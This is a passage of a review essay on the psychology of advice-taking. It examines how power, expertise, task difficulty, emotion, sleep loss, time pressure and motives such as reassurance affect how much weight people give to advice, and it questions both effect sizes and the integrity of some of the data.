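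The next three experiments varied the adviser's ability. In Experiment 2 (132 students), the better adviser had practised ten times with feedback. In Experiment 3 (199 students) and Experiment 4 (202 adults online), the better adviser had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session and the other in the middle. Everyone in Experiment 4 wrote about having power, then learned that they would later either compete or cooperate with the adviser. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice completely.

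| Participants | Ordinary adviser | Better adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, high power | 68% | 76% |
| Experiment 2, low power | 23% | 9% |
| Experiment 3, high power | 53% | 56% |
| Experiment 3, low power | 31% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, high power, expecting to compete | 37% | 39% |
| Experiment 4, high power, expecting to cooperate | 36% | 15% |

Participants who felt powerless ignored the better adviser less often than the ordinary one. Those who felt powerful did so only when they expected to cooperate with the adviser.

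The evidence that competitiveness leads powerful people to discount expert advice is mixed. In Experiment 3, students with an expert adviser rated their competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7 if they felt powerful and 4.32 if they felt powerless, while the ratings of students with an average adviser hardly differed. But students gave these ratings after deciding whether to follow the advice, so rejecting an expert may have made them feel competitive. The path from power through competitiveness and confidence accounted for only about 0.05 of the weight given to experts, while power lowered the weight of advice by 0.23 overall. Experiment 4 is a stronger test because Tost and colleagues randomly assigned who would expect to compete. However, it had no low-power group, so it cannot show that power itself makes people competitive.

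The size of these effects is also open to doubt. In Experiment 2, students who felt powerful gave advice a weight of 0.14 and those who felt powerless gave it 0.63, a gap of 0.49. See and colleagues used a similar essay and also asked about coins in jars, but found a gap of only 0.09.

Questions about the data add to these doubts. Other researchers have alleged that several other papers co-written by Francesca Gino contain fabricated data, which she denies fabricating. Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report the origin of the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four of the experiments with Tost and Larrick. Her involvement is not evidence that anything is wrong with the experiments, and the site does not check the co-authors' reports. But until another team repeats the experiments, the claim that powerful people ignore experts and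 novices alike is uncertain. The more modest claim that feeling powerful reduces advice-taking does not depend on these experiments, because it is also supported by the paper by See and colleagues, which Gino did not co-write.

### People who hold real power

Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from having it for years, and psychologists disagree about how reliably these writing exercises change behaviour. Two studies of people at work suggest that the link between power and advice-taking is weaker or more complicated outside the laboratory.

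See and colleagues surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Each person rated their own power at work, and an average of four colleagues rated that person's openness to advice. Those with more power seemed slightly less open, but only after adjusting for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together and how highly the colleagues rated the person as a leader. Without the adjustment, the correlation was −0.09, which is not significant. Colleagues also tended to rate people they considered good leaders as open to advice. This suggests that taking advice does not make a leader look weak, although people may give colleagues they like high ratings on everything.

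De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, asked subordinates to rate 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel. Overall, supervisors who felt more powerful did not take less advice. They took less only if they saw their power mainly as an opportunity, for example to make decisions, rather than as a responsibility. The sample was small, and some questions were about whether supervisors disliked being told what to do, though a supervisor who dislikes that may still use good advice.

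De Wit and colleagues then ran two experiments, one of them with 217 people in positions of power in Chile and the Netherlands. These participants estimated prices, such as the cost of a luxury holiday, before and after seeing what they believed was an expert's estimate. In between, some wrote about their power at work as a responsibility and others as an opportunity. Across the studies, people took more advice when they saw power as a responsibility, apparently because they valued advice more, not because they were less confident. This is compatible with the role of confidence in See and colleagues' results, because See and colleagues compared people who felt more and less powerful, while De Wit and colleagues compared powerful people with one another.

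Experiments on students and online participants can help show whether feeling powerful affects how people use advice, but they can't show how large the effect is for a minister or chief executive. Even among volunteers, the online adults in Tost and colleagues' Experiment 4 ignored advice much less often than students who had written the same kind of essay, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

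Leaders also often receive advice from people with less authority than they have, whereas the essay experiments change only how the decision-maker feels. Pittinsky and Poon (2005), in *Upward Advice Transmission to Leaders in Organizations*, suggest that advice to leaders may depend on the leader, the follower, their relationship, the advice itself and the structure of the organisation. A subordinate who expects the boss to ignore bad news may never mention it, and the weight of advice measures only how much people use the advice they receive.

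### Professional experience

Experience can also make people less receptive to advice, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 lay people recruited online. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events. Everyone saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others read that it came from people.

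The advice about the photograph was nearly perfect, but the quality of the three forecasts varied much more. The table gives their Brier scores, which measure error from 0 (perfect) to 2. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.50.

| Event | Probability given as advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230 cars) | 0.08 |
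| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom formally begins to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The lay people gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, as participants did in most of the paper's other experiments. The professionals heavily discounted it whatever the source. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice supposedly came from people, but the professionals' were less accurate when it supposedly came from an algorithm.

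The professionals clearly discounted the algorithm's advice, but it is less clear that this made them less accurate, as Logg and colleagues conclude. The three forecasts given as advice had an average Brier score of 0.68, so someone who adopted all of them would have done worse than someone who answered 50% each time. Giving this advice more weight would not reliably have helped. The groups' first estimates may also have differed, and three events are too few to separate skill from luck.

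The experiment also compared people by professional experience rather than proven skill. The professionals forecast more often at work than the lay people did, but their final forecasts were no more accurate. If they had no advantage in accuracy, they had no good reason to give the advice less weight.

Other professionals have shown a similar reluctance. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating jury verdicts. But the British general practitioners, on average, gave the cancer-risk algorithm slightly more weight than their own estimates. These differences are a reason not to assume that officials will respond to advice as online volunteers do, or that all professionals will respond alike.

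### Easy and hard questions

Confidence also depends on how difficult a question seems. According to MBA Depot's summary of *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, a 2007 paper by Gino and Don Moore, people give advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. This may be because they notice how hard they find a question but forget that the adviser may find it just as hard.

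Difficulty alone does not change the best weight to give advice. Suppose a decision-maker and an adviser are equally accurate, and a harder question doubles both their typical errors. Both error variances quadruple, but their ratio stays the same, so the advice still deserves a weight of 0.5. A harder question justifies more weight only if it increases the decision-maker's errors by a larger factor than the adviser's. A decision-maker who finds a question hard may wrongly assume that the adviser finds it easier.

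Moore is now unsure whether the paper's claims are true. In a 2024 statement on Many Co-Authors, he wrote that he believed Gino had collected and analysed the data, that he had never had access to the raw data, and that a replication had failed to confirm the results.

The simpler idea that people take more advice when they feel less sure has better support. Wang and Du's participants did so with blurred photographs, but they still favoured their own estimates, so the result does not show that people rely too much on advice when a task is hard.

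Task difficulty may also change whose advice people prefer. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson ran three online experiments using a task with a correct answer. As the task became harder, participants relied more on an algorithm relative to other people's answers. This shift could be sensible if algorithms perform better on hard questions, so it does not show that participants gave the algorithm too much weight.

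## Emotion, stress and time pressure

People's emotional state can change how sure they feel of an answer and how far they trust an adviser, even when the question and the adviser stay the same. Psychologists distinguish incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated to the decision, from integral emotions, which come from the decision itself or the people involved in it. A manager who is still angry about a parking fine when a colleague offers a sales forecast feels incidental anger. If the manager is angry because the colleague's last forecast lost the company a client, the anger is integral.

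Getting a parking fine should not change how much weight a manager gives a colleague's forecast, because the fine is not evidence about the colleague's accuracy. If the colleague's earlier forecast was bad, however, the manager may be right to give the next one less weight, since that is evidence.

### Anger and gratitude

Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, ran two experiments on incidental emotion. In the first, 109 students estimated three people's weights from photographs. Each then watched one of three film clips, all under four minutes long, and did a short writing task. The clips showed unfair treatment (to cause anger), an unexpected favour from coworkers (to cause gratitude) or fish on the Great Barrier Reef (neutral). The students then estimated the weights again while able to see estimates they believed were another participant's. In the second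 experiment, 107 people also reported how much they trusted this adviser.

| Film clip | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Trust in the adviser (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.39 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.67 |

Trust explained most of the gap between grateful and angry participants, which fell from 0.34 to 0.12 when Gino and Schweitzer controlled for it.

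Grateful participants also became the most accurate, because the advice was good. It was never more than 10 pounds off, while first estimates were off by about 23 pounds on average, so the best weight to give the advice was probably above 0.8, more than even grateful participants gave it. With poor advice, gratitude could have made them less accurate. The evidence that anger harmed accuracy is weaker, since in the first experiment angry participants' estimates improved by 4.7 pounds and neutral participants' by 4.5.

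These effects are surprisingly large. The gratitude clip raised the weight of advice by more than twice the difference that Bailey and colleagues found between neutral and high-quality advisers. The doubts about Gino's data apply here too. Schweitzer reports on the Many Co-Authors page for *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love* that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, and that he never had the raw data and has no data with which to reproduce the results.

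Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, tried to test both emotions again. Online, 132 Australian adults wrote about a time when they felt angry, a time when they felt grateful, or a normal weekday. Neither emotion rose measurably, so the experiment could not test the effect and does not count as a failed replication. Participants rated their emotions only after making 12 more estimates, and a brief feeling could have faded by then.

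### Whom the emotion is about

Anger and gratitude are both usually directed at another person, so comparing them cannot show whether pleasant emotions in general make people take more advice. De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014), in *Emotions in advice taking*, argue that an emotion's target matters as well as its pleasantness. Gratitude is a favourable view of someone else, so it should increase advice-taking, while pride is a favourable view of oneself and should reduce it. They predict the reverse for unpleasant emotions, with anger at another person reducing advice-taking and shame about oneself increasing it. In five experiments, they found that target and pleasantness combined to affect advice-taking, and that the adviser's perceived ability explained the effect.

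*Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (Tzioti, 2010), a dissertation, describes three experiments on the same theory that also compare integral with incidental emotion. In each, 86 to 90 students played junior managers who had to forecast coffee sales, decide whether to launch a potato-chip product, or choose a branding strategy for ice cream. The students recalled or read about an emotional episode, then received advice either from the other person in that episode or from someone unconnected with it.

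| Task and emotion | Weight on advice from the person in the episode | Weight on advice from someone unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee sales, gratitude | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Coffee sales, anger | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Product launch, anger | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Product launch, shame | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Branding, gratitude | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Branding, pride | 0.08 | 0.28 |

All six differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Only two are significant on their own by the usual two-sided test (gratitude in the coffee task and anger in the product launch), but in each experiment the two emotions differed significantly in how they changed the weight given to advice.

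The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with Gino and Schweitzer's results. When the adviser had nothing to do with the emotion, angry students in the coffee task gave the advice slightly more weight than grateful ones did, whereas Gino and Schweitzer found that grateful participants gave it almost 0.4 more weight than angry ones. With about 22 students in each group, the coffee task would almost certainly have detected a true gap of that size. The tasks differed, and Tzioti's students may have set the emotion aside once they knew the adviser was a stranger. Even so, the effect of incidental anger and gratitude is much less certain than Gino and Schweitzer's paper suggests.

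Integral emotion has better support, but it is not necessarily a source of error. In Tzioti's scenarios, the colleague who caused anger had helped poorly with a personal problem, while the one who caused gratitude had worked hard to make a branding project succeed. A decision-maker who felt nothing might reasonably trust the second colleague more. To isolate the effect of emotion, an experiment would have to give everyone the same evidence of the adviser's ability and vary only how they felt.

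### Anxiety

Anxiety and anger are both unpleasant, but anxiety comes with uncertainty, while angry people tend to feel sure of themselves. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) therefore predicted that anxiety would lower people's confidence in their own judgment and make them take more advice. They reported eight experiments, which Brooks describes in detail in her dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013).

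In the first experiment, 102 students estimated how much people weighed, then watched either a clip of a mountain-climbing accident, meant to make them anxious, or the reef film. Of those who saw the accident, 90% asked for advice before estimating again, compared with 72% of the others. Among those who asked, the accident group gave the advice a weight of 0.55 and the reef group 0.39. In the second experiment, which added a clip meant to cause anger, anger reduced advice-taking and anxiety increased it.

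The fourth experiment tested whether anxiety leads people to take more advice by lowering their confidence or by impairing their attention. Its 122 participants wrote about either an anxious experience or their usual evenings, then took an attention test in which they had to name the colour a word was printed in, such as yellow for the word "red". Anxious participants did worse on the test and were less confident in their judgments. They gave advice a weight of 0.61, against 0.36 for the others. Lower confidence explained part of this difference, but performance on the attention test did not predict how much advice people took.

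Wang and Du use the same two factors, confidence in oneself and trust in the adviser, to explain discounting in general. An emotion could act on either. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* suggests that emotion could also affect advice-taking because anxious people want emotional support as well as information, and a kind adviser can offer both.

#### Telling good advice from bad

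Taking more advice usually corrects egocentric discounting, so anxiety could make people more accurate, but it becomes harmful if anxious people also stop distinguishing good advice from bad. Two of the experiments tested this by varying what participants knew about the adviser. In one, 118 students estimated the value of coins in jars and learned that their adviser had come within 25 cents of the true value either 80% or 50% of the time. In the other, 139 students learned that their adviser would earn money either when their estimates were accurate or when they were too high.

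| Participants | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Anxious | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Suppose the decision-maker's error variance is 1, a good adviser's is also 1 and a poor adviser's is 4, with independent errors. If people use the weights in the first two columns, anxious people end up with an error variance of 0.51 after good advice and calm people with 0.55. After poor advice, calm people end up with 0.84 and anxious people with 1.60, which is worse than the 1 they would have had if they had ignored the advice. Anxiety would then reduce error slightly when the advice is good and increase it much more when the advice is poor.

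The experiments don't show whether this did harm, because Brooks reports how much advice people used but not how accurate they became. The adviser who was right 50% of the time, meaning within 25 cents, was probably far more accurate than the participants. In a pilot study with similar jars, the average estimate was $2.30 too low, and individual estimates typically differed from that average by almost $4. Such an adviser deserves a lot of weight, so the anxious students' 0.60 may have been closer to the best weight than the calm students' 0.11, even though the anxious students ignored the difference between advisers.

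The statistical evidence is also mixed. Anxiety significantly reduced the effect of the adviser's past accuracy on how much advice people took. The corresponding results for payment, and for absurdly high or low advice in another experiment, fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). According to Many Co-Authors' page for *Anxiety, Advice, And The Ability To Discern*, Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and her co-authors do not know whether she was involved in the other three. Neither co-author has the data needed to reproduce any of the results.

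### Lack of sleep and acute stress

A different team, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), found a milder version of the same pattern in tired people. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, they kept 46 students awake all night and let 50 others sleep normally. In the morning, everyone estimated 30 distances between European cities, with advice from someone who had supposedly ranked 7th or 52nd out of 100 people.

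Tired students gave advice an average weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for rested students. Most of the difference came from the mediocre adviser, whose advice tired students weighted at 0.34 and rested students at 0.22. Tired students weighted the good adviser's advice at 0.53 and rested students at 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Tired students still gave the good adviser more weight than the mediocre one, but by a smaller margin than rested students did.

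Relying more on advice did not clearly make the tired students less accurate. Their first estimates were off by 52% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%, so that adviser deserved a weight of roughly 0.47, more than the tired students gave. With the good adviser, the tired students caught up with the rested ones, and both groups' final estimates were off by about 23%. Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired people may rely on advice to compensate for their own poorer judgment, but they did not measure confidence, so the cause is uncertain.

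Acute stress is the body's short-term reaction to a threat or challenge, which raises heart rate and levels of the hormone cortisol. In *Social learning under acute stress*, Cingl (2018) put some of 140 participants through a stressful procedure and the rest through a control procedure. Participants judged probabilities before and after the procedure, using private information and their observations of other people's decisions. Heart rate, cortisol and a mood questionnaire all confirmed that the stressful procedure had worked. Cingl expected stress to increase the weight people gave to others' decisions, but found no effect.

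That result conflicts with the experiments on anxiety, since stress and anxiety overlap. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. Watching what others decide differs somewhat from receiving advice, and a probability puzzle with clear rules may cause less self-doubt than guessing the value of a jar of coins. The reported effect of anxiety could also be too large. An experiment that induced stress in the same way but used an ordinary judge-advisor task would help distinguish these explanations.

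### Time pressure

A deadline could make people rely on advice less or more. They have less time to read the advice, consider the reasons for it and combine it with their own estimate, so they may keep their first answer. But they also have less time to form an opinion, and people without one, like Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded students, have no estimate of their own to favour over the advice.

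Which effect is stronger probably depends on when the advice arrives. If it comes after a first estimate, as in the usual experiment, hurrying people can only limit how well they consider it. If it comes first, hurrying them mainly limits their own thinking. An experiment that imposes a deadline only after the first estimate could therefore miss most of the effect of time pressure on someone whose emergency briefing opens with a recommendation.

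The direct evidence on time pressure is weak. When Trouche and colleagues told participants to answer quickly, the weight participants gave to ordinary advice hardly changed, but they answered only about a second faster. In one of the anxiety experiments, students had three minutes to solve a mathematics problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in that time. Anxious students chose the adviser's answer 68% of the time and calm students 41%. Both groups had the same deadline, however, so the experiment cannot show how the deadline itself affected their choices.

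None of these experiments used an AI adviser. If an AI system answers in seconds, a deadline of a few minutes will make the person less accurate but not the system. Suppose the two are equally accurate when there is plenty of time, and the deadline doubles the person's typical error, raising their error variance from 1 to 4. The best weight on the AI's advice then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who raises their weight from 0.4 to 0.6 under the deadline still relies on the AI too little. As with a harder question, the deadline justifies more reliance on the AI only because it reduces the person's accuracy more than the AI's.

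The same deadline also leaves less time to notice when the AI has made a serious mistake. A higher average weight on advice could come from sensible reliance on a better adviser, from a failure to check, or from both. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would need to measure how accurate people are without advice under the same deadline, how often they follow correct advice, and how often they follow incorrect advice.

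### Decisions in a crisis

In a crisis, a decision-maker may be anxious, angry, tired and short of time at once, and the separate findings on these conditions do not support a single prediction about advice-taking. Anxiety and lack of sleep seem to increase it, and fear of blame may lead people to ask for more advice. Anger seems to reduce advice-taking, especially when the adviser caused the anger, for instance by failing to foresee the crisis. Time pressure could increase or reduce it.

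We can't assume that the effects of stress and time pressure simply add up. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes experiments in which 42 people faced a mock job interview. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions until the researchers added time pressure. The finding concerns decisions in general, not the use of advice, but it suggests that studying each condition separately can miss their combined effect.

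The sleep experiment offers the most useful guidance because it measured accuracy and does not depend on Gino's data. Tired people relied more on a mediocre adviser than rested people did, and they did as well as rested people when the adviser was good. That is a reason to check advisers' records before an emergency, while there is still time to replace a poor one. The participants were students estimating distances with no time limit and nothing at stake, so the experiment is not evidence about experienced crisis managers, who may have learned to work while tired or afraid.

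## Why decision-makers ask for advice

The weight of advice measures how people use advice once they have it. Before that, they have to decide whether to ask, whom to ask, how to word the question and when to stop asking. In the usual judge-advisor experiment, researchers make these decisions for the participants, so the results show little about why people want advice. Their reasons matter because someone who asks to avoid blame or to feel better about a choice may consult advisers often without becoming more accurate.

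### Harvey and Fischer's motives

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer drew on one experiment to propose three motives: accepting help, improving judgment and sharing responsibility. Participants received low, medium or high training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. In the test that followed, they could use advice but no longer learned the right answers. The table gives the result behind each motive and the behaviour that would be clearer evidence for it. It also includes reassurance, which other researchers have studied since.

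| Motive | Harvey and Fischer's result | Behaviour that would be clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting help | Even experienced participants took some advice from novices | Taking more advice when the adviser will find out |
| Improving judgment | Participants took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap | Asking well-informed, independent people, and asking more when unsure |
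| Sharing responsibility | Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments | Asking more when other people will judge the decision |
| Reassurance | Not tested | Asking people who are likely to agree, and stopping once somebody does |

The evidence that people ask for advice to improve their judgment is the most convincing. The other two results could also come from a wish to be accurate. If a novice's typical error is twice an experienced person's and their errors are independent, the experienced person will be most accurate by giving the novice's advice a weight of 0.2, so they may be taking some of it for accuracy rather than out of courtesy.

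Higher stakes change the best weight to give advice only if they change the decision-maker's or the adviser's accuracy. But people who usually give advice too little weight may try harder when a judgment is important, and doubling that weight could bring them closer to the best one. To show that people want to share responsibility, an experiment would have to vary whether anyone else will know they took advice.

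Separate evidence suggests that people respond to advice as a form of help. According to a journal newsletter (OBHDP, 2024), Maxim Milyavsky and Yaniv Gvili proposed that people seek and use the same information more when it is called "advice" rather than "opinion", because advice suggests that the other person cares about them.

### How many opinions people collect

If people ask for advice to become more accurate, they should ask for more when they have reason to doubt their first answer. Hütter and Ache (2016) tested this in *Seeking advice* by letting participants decide how many opinions to see. In one experiment, 44 students estimated the calories in 20 dishes. After each estimate they saw one piece of advice, either close to their own figure or about 250 calories away, and could then ask for more, up to a limit of 20.

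Students looked at about eight estimates per dish, 8.8 when the advice was distant and 7.3 when it was close. In a further experiment with 58 students, only the first estimate was deliberately close or distant, and the computer drew the rest at random from a realistic range. Students looked at about ten estimates, and again looked at slightly more when the first was distant (10.7) than when it was close (9.8).

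Hütter and Ache argue that the results suggest people wanted information, because people who wanted affirmation would have preferred close advice. This is plausible, but someone who wants affirmation also has a reason to keep asking after a disagreement, in the hope that the next person will agree. A better test would be whether people stop asking as soon as they see an estimate close to their own.

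Whatever their motive, the students made little use of the estimates they collected. Someone who weighs every opinion equally, including their own, should give the average of ten others a weight of 10/11, or 0.91. In the experiment with realistic advice, students gave it 0.15 when the first estimate was close and 0.22 when it was distant. Each additional estimate raised the weight by less than 0.01.

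A simple calculation shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose everyone's errors are independent, with a variance of 1. Someone who asks ten people and gives their average a weight of 0.2 has an error variance of 0.64. Someone who asks one person and takes the midpoint has an error variance of 0.50. Equal weights on all eleven opinions would give 0.09. Asking more people therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer than asking one person and giving that opinion equal weight.

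### Paying for advice

People who pay for advice presumably expect it to be useful. *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) examined whether the payment itself changes how much they use it. Participants estimated the dates of events in American history, with advice from randomly chosen earlier participants. They knew the advice was chosen this way, so they had no reason to think that paid advice was better than free advice.

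In the first study, 69 of 73 students accepted advice on 15 questions when it was free, and 41 bought it when it cost $4. Students earned 40 cents for each estimate within ten years of the right date, so buyers recovered the $4 only if the advice gave them ten more such estimates out of 15. Many buyers must have greatly overrated the advice, ignored the arithmetic or wanted something other than money from it.

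The students who bought advice might have been those who needed it most. So in the second study, all 88 participants received both free and paid advice, whether they wanted it or not. In the third, a coin toss determined whether participants who had asked for advice had to pay for it.

| Study | Weight on free advice | Weight on paid advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose whether to buy advice for $4 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
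| Everyone received advice and paid $4 for half of it | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| A coin toss decided whether they paid $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| A coin toss decided whether they paid $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Charging for advice reduced how many people asked for it but increased how closely they followed it, which is a good reason to study asking and using separately. The best weight to give the advice was about 0.5, because the advisers were about as accurate as the participants. The $1 price brought people closer to this weight, but at $2 and $4 they gave the advice too much weight. If errors are independent with a variance of 1, the final error variance is 0.50 at a weight of 0.46 and 0.60 at a weight of 0.72.

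Gino attributes the effect to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep using something because one has already paid for it. Participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy did not explain the effect, but those ratings were almost unrelated to how much people followed the advice. This is surprising because trust in the advice strongly predicted how much weight people gave it in Wang and Du's study.

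Gino's paper on paid advice, which she wrote alone, needs more caution than most. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed her after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. She denies any misconduct. Many Co-Authors' page for the paper, *Living #136*, contains no statement from her about it.

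In an independent study, *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) also found that participants gave identical, useful information more weight when it was costly. They had expected the sunk-cost fallacy to cause this, but concluded that paying more likely strengthens people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely the evidence resembles it. They also found that the extra weight could bring people's beliefs closer to the correct probabilities. Paying may therefore help people who would otherwise ignore good information, but harm those who already use it enough.

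### Credit and blame

Asking for advice protects a decision-maker from blame only if people hold the adviser partly responsible when things go wrong. But in five studies reported in *Other-serving bias in advice-taking* (Palmeira, Spassova and Keh, 2015), decision-makers held advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, and themselves more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones.

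Palmeira and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Suppose an investor buys a share on an adviser's recommendation. If the price rises, the result matches the recommendation, so in hindsight it seems to have been under the adviser's control. If the price falls, the adviser doesn't seem to have controlled the result, and the investor remembers having made the final choice.

An adviser who receives more credit than blame could keep a better reputation than their record deserves. This seems to conflict with Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, but judging responsibility for an outcome is different from judging accuracy. A person could excuse an adviser for a loss and still trust the next recommendation less.

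These results concern how decision-makers divide responsibility in their own minds. Someone who wants protection cares more about what a boss, a court or the voters will think, and they may be less generous, so the results don't show that seeking advice for protection is futile.

The evidence on AI is also incomplete. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research on how people judge a driver who uses either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for decisions, even when they regarded it as just a tool. One of the researchers said such assistants remain "far from human standards".

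This doesn't mean that the AI reduces the driver's blame, because observers can blame an assistant without blaming the person who relied on it any less. To test whether it does, an experiment would have to compare how harshly people judge the same bad decision when the decision-maker followed an AI, followed a human expert, ignored either one or asked nobody.

The wish for protection can also affect how people use advice. A decision-maker who wants to be able to say "I did what the adviser recommended" has a reason to adopt the advice whole rather than settle on a midpoint between the advice and their own estimate. If the decision-maker and the adviser are equally accurate, this gives up the benefit of averaging. But it could improve accuracy if the adviser is much better and the decision-maker would otherwise have discounted the advice.

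### Choosing advisers who agree

People who want reassurance should prefer advisers who tend to agree with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung) tested this in nine experiments, with 360 participants after exclusions. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or estimated when historical events took place. They first worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each question. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser named in each row.

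| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| Agrees more over agrees less | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% (not significant) | 49% (not significant) | 83% |

When participants learned the right answers, they strongly preferred an accurate adviser to one who agreed with them. Without that feedback, they tended to choose the adviser who agreed with them more, but had no consistent preference between an agreeing adviser and an accurate one. Individuals differed widely, and some always chose the agreeing adviser.

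People who prefer advisers who agree with them may be looking for accuracy rather than reassurance, since agreement can be a sign of accuracy when the adviser's errors are independent of their own. In these experiments the errors weren't independent, because the computer based the agreeing adviser's answers on the participant's. The agreeing adviser's advice reduced participants' average error on dates by only 1.5 years, compared with 9.7 years for the accurate adviser's.

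More direct evidence on reassurance comes from five studies of "motivated advice seeking" by Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer, which included real requests for advice on the website Reddit. According to TEBI's *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), an article on an investment website, the main results were:

- Expecting an adviser to support their favourite option made participants in one experiment 43% more likely to ask that adviser.
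- When people described a dilemma they faced, they gave an average of 0.32 more reasons for their preferred option than for the alternatives.
- Advisers correctly identified the preferred option 63% of the time, and recommended it 70% of the time.
- Advice that matched people's preference made them more confident and more satisfied, and they rated it as more useful.

The first result is the strongest evidence of a wish for reassurance. The second is weaker, because people usually have more reasons for the option they prefer, which may be why they prefer it. The third suggests advisers pick up hints imperfectly, since guessing between two options would be right half the time. An adviser may also recommend the preferred option because it is better.

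Many of the decisions were also matters of taste. The Irish Times' *The truth about financial advice* (2025) mentions quitting a job, booking a holiday and renovating a kitchen. Someone who likes quiet beaches may sensibly ask a friend who likes them too, and will probably get the recommendation they expected. Asking a like-minded friend is more harmful when the question has a right answer that the friend doesn't know.

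In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova tested whether advisers can increase demand for their advice by confirming what everyone already believes, and rejected the hypothesis. Their participants had shared expectations and a reward for guessing correctly, whereas many people with a real dilemma have a favourite option and are not paid for being right. This could explain the different results, and it suggests that people look for agreement mainly when they have a personal stake in one answer.

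The danger of looking for agreement grows with the number of advisers. Suppose someone has the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and each adviser is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that at least one adviser will support the wrong answer is 30% with one adviser, 66% with three, and 83% with five. A person who stops at the first supporter will often end up more confident in a wrong answer while appearing to have consulted carefully.

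### How the question shapes the answer

People who choose a good adviser can still influence the advice by revealing their own view. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people asking for numerical advice included their own estimate in the question 20% to 50% of the time. A summary of the paper in OBHDP (2024) reports that people did this more when they wanted to appear capable and hard-working, and less when they wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. Including an estimate made a better impression but led to a less accurate final decision.

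The wish to look competent can also stop people from asking at all. *Seeking Advice in the Workplace* (2022), a dissertation, describes it as a common cause of reluctance to seek advice. Mentioning their own estimate may be a compromise, since it lets people ask for help while showing that they have already done some work.

Decision-makers who include their own estimate in the question add to the effect of egocentric discounting. Suppose a decision-maker thinks that two cities are 400 km apart and tells this to an adviser who would independently have said 600 km. The adviser moves 30% of the way towards the decision-maker's estimate and says 540 km. If the decision-maker gives this advice a weight of 0.39, the final answer is about 455 km, whereas the same weight on the adviser's independent opinion would have given 478 km. The independent opinion has therefore had an effective weight of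 only 0.27.

Advisers may also learn to say what people want to hear. *Do we advise as one likes?* (2025) found that advisers adjust their advice towards the other person's opinion, and that having earlier advice accepted or rejected can shape this habit. Language models raise a similar concern because they can learn to agree with their users.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that the common advice to think for yourself before asking anyone else can backfire, because someone who has thought hard about a decision has their own conclusion in mind and is more likely to mention it. A decision-maker can avoid this by writing down a first estimate and not mentioning it when asking for advice.

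## Groups that receive advice and groups that give it

Juries, boards and cabinets often hear outside advice before they decide together. A group has good reason to adjust its judgment less than one person would, because that judgment already combines several opinions. Researchers disagree about whether groups resist advice more than this justifies. When a group gives advice, its joint opinion may deserve more weight than one adviser's, which raises the question of whether decision-makers give it that weight.

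### The dispute over pairs

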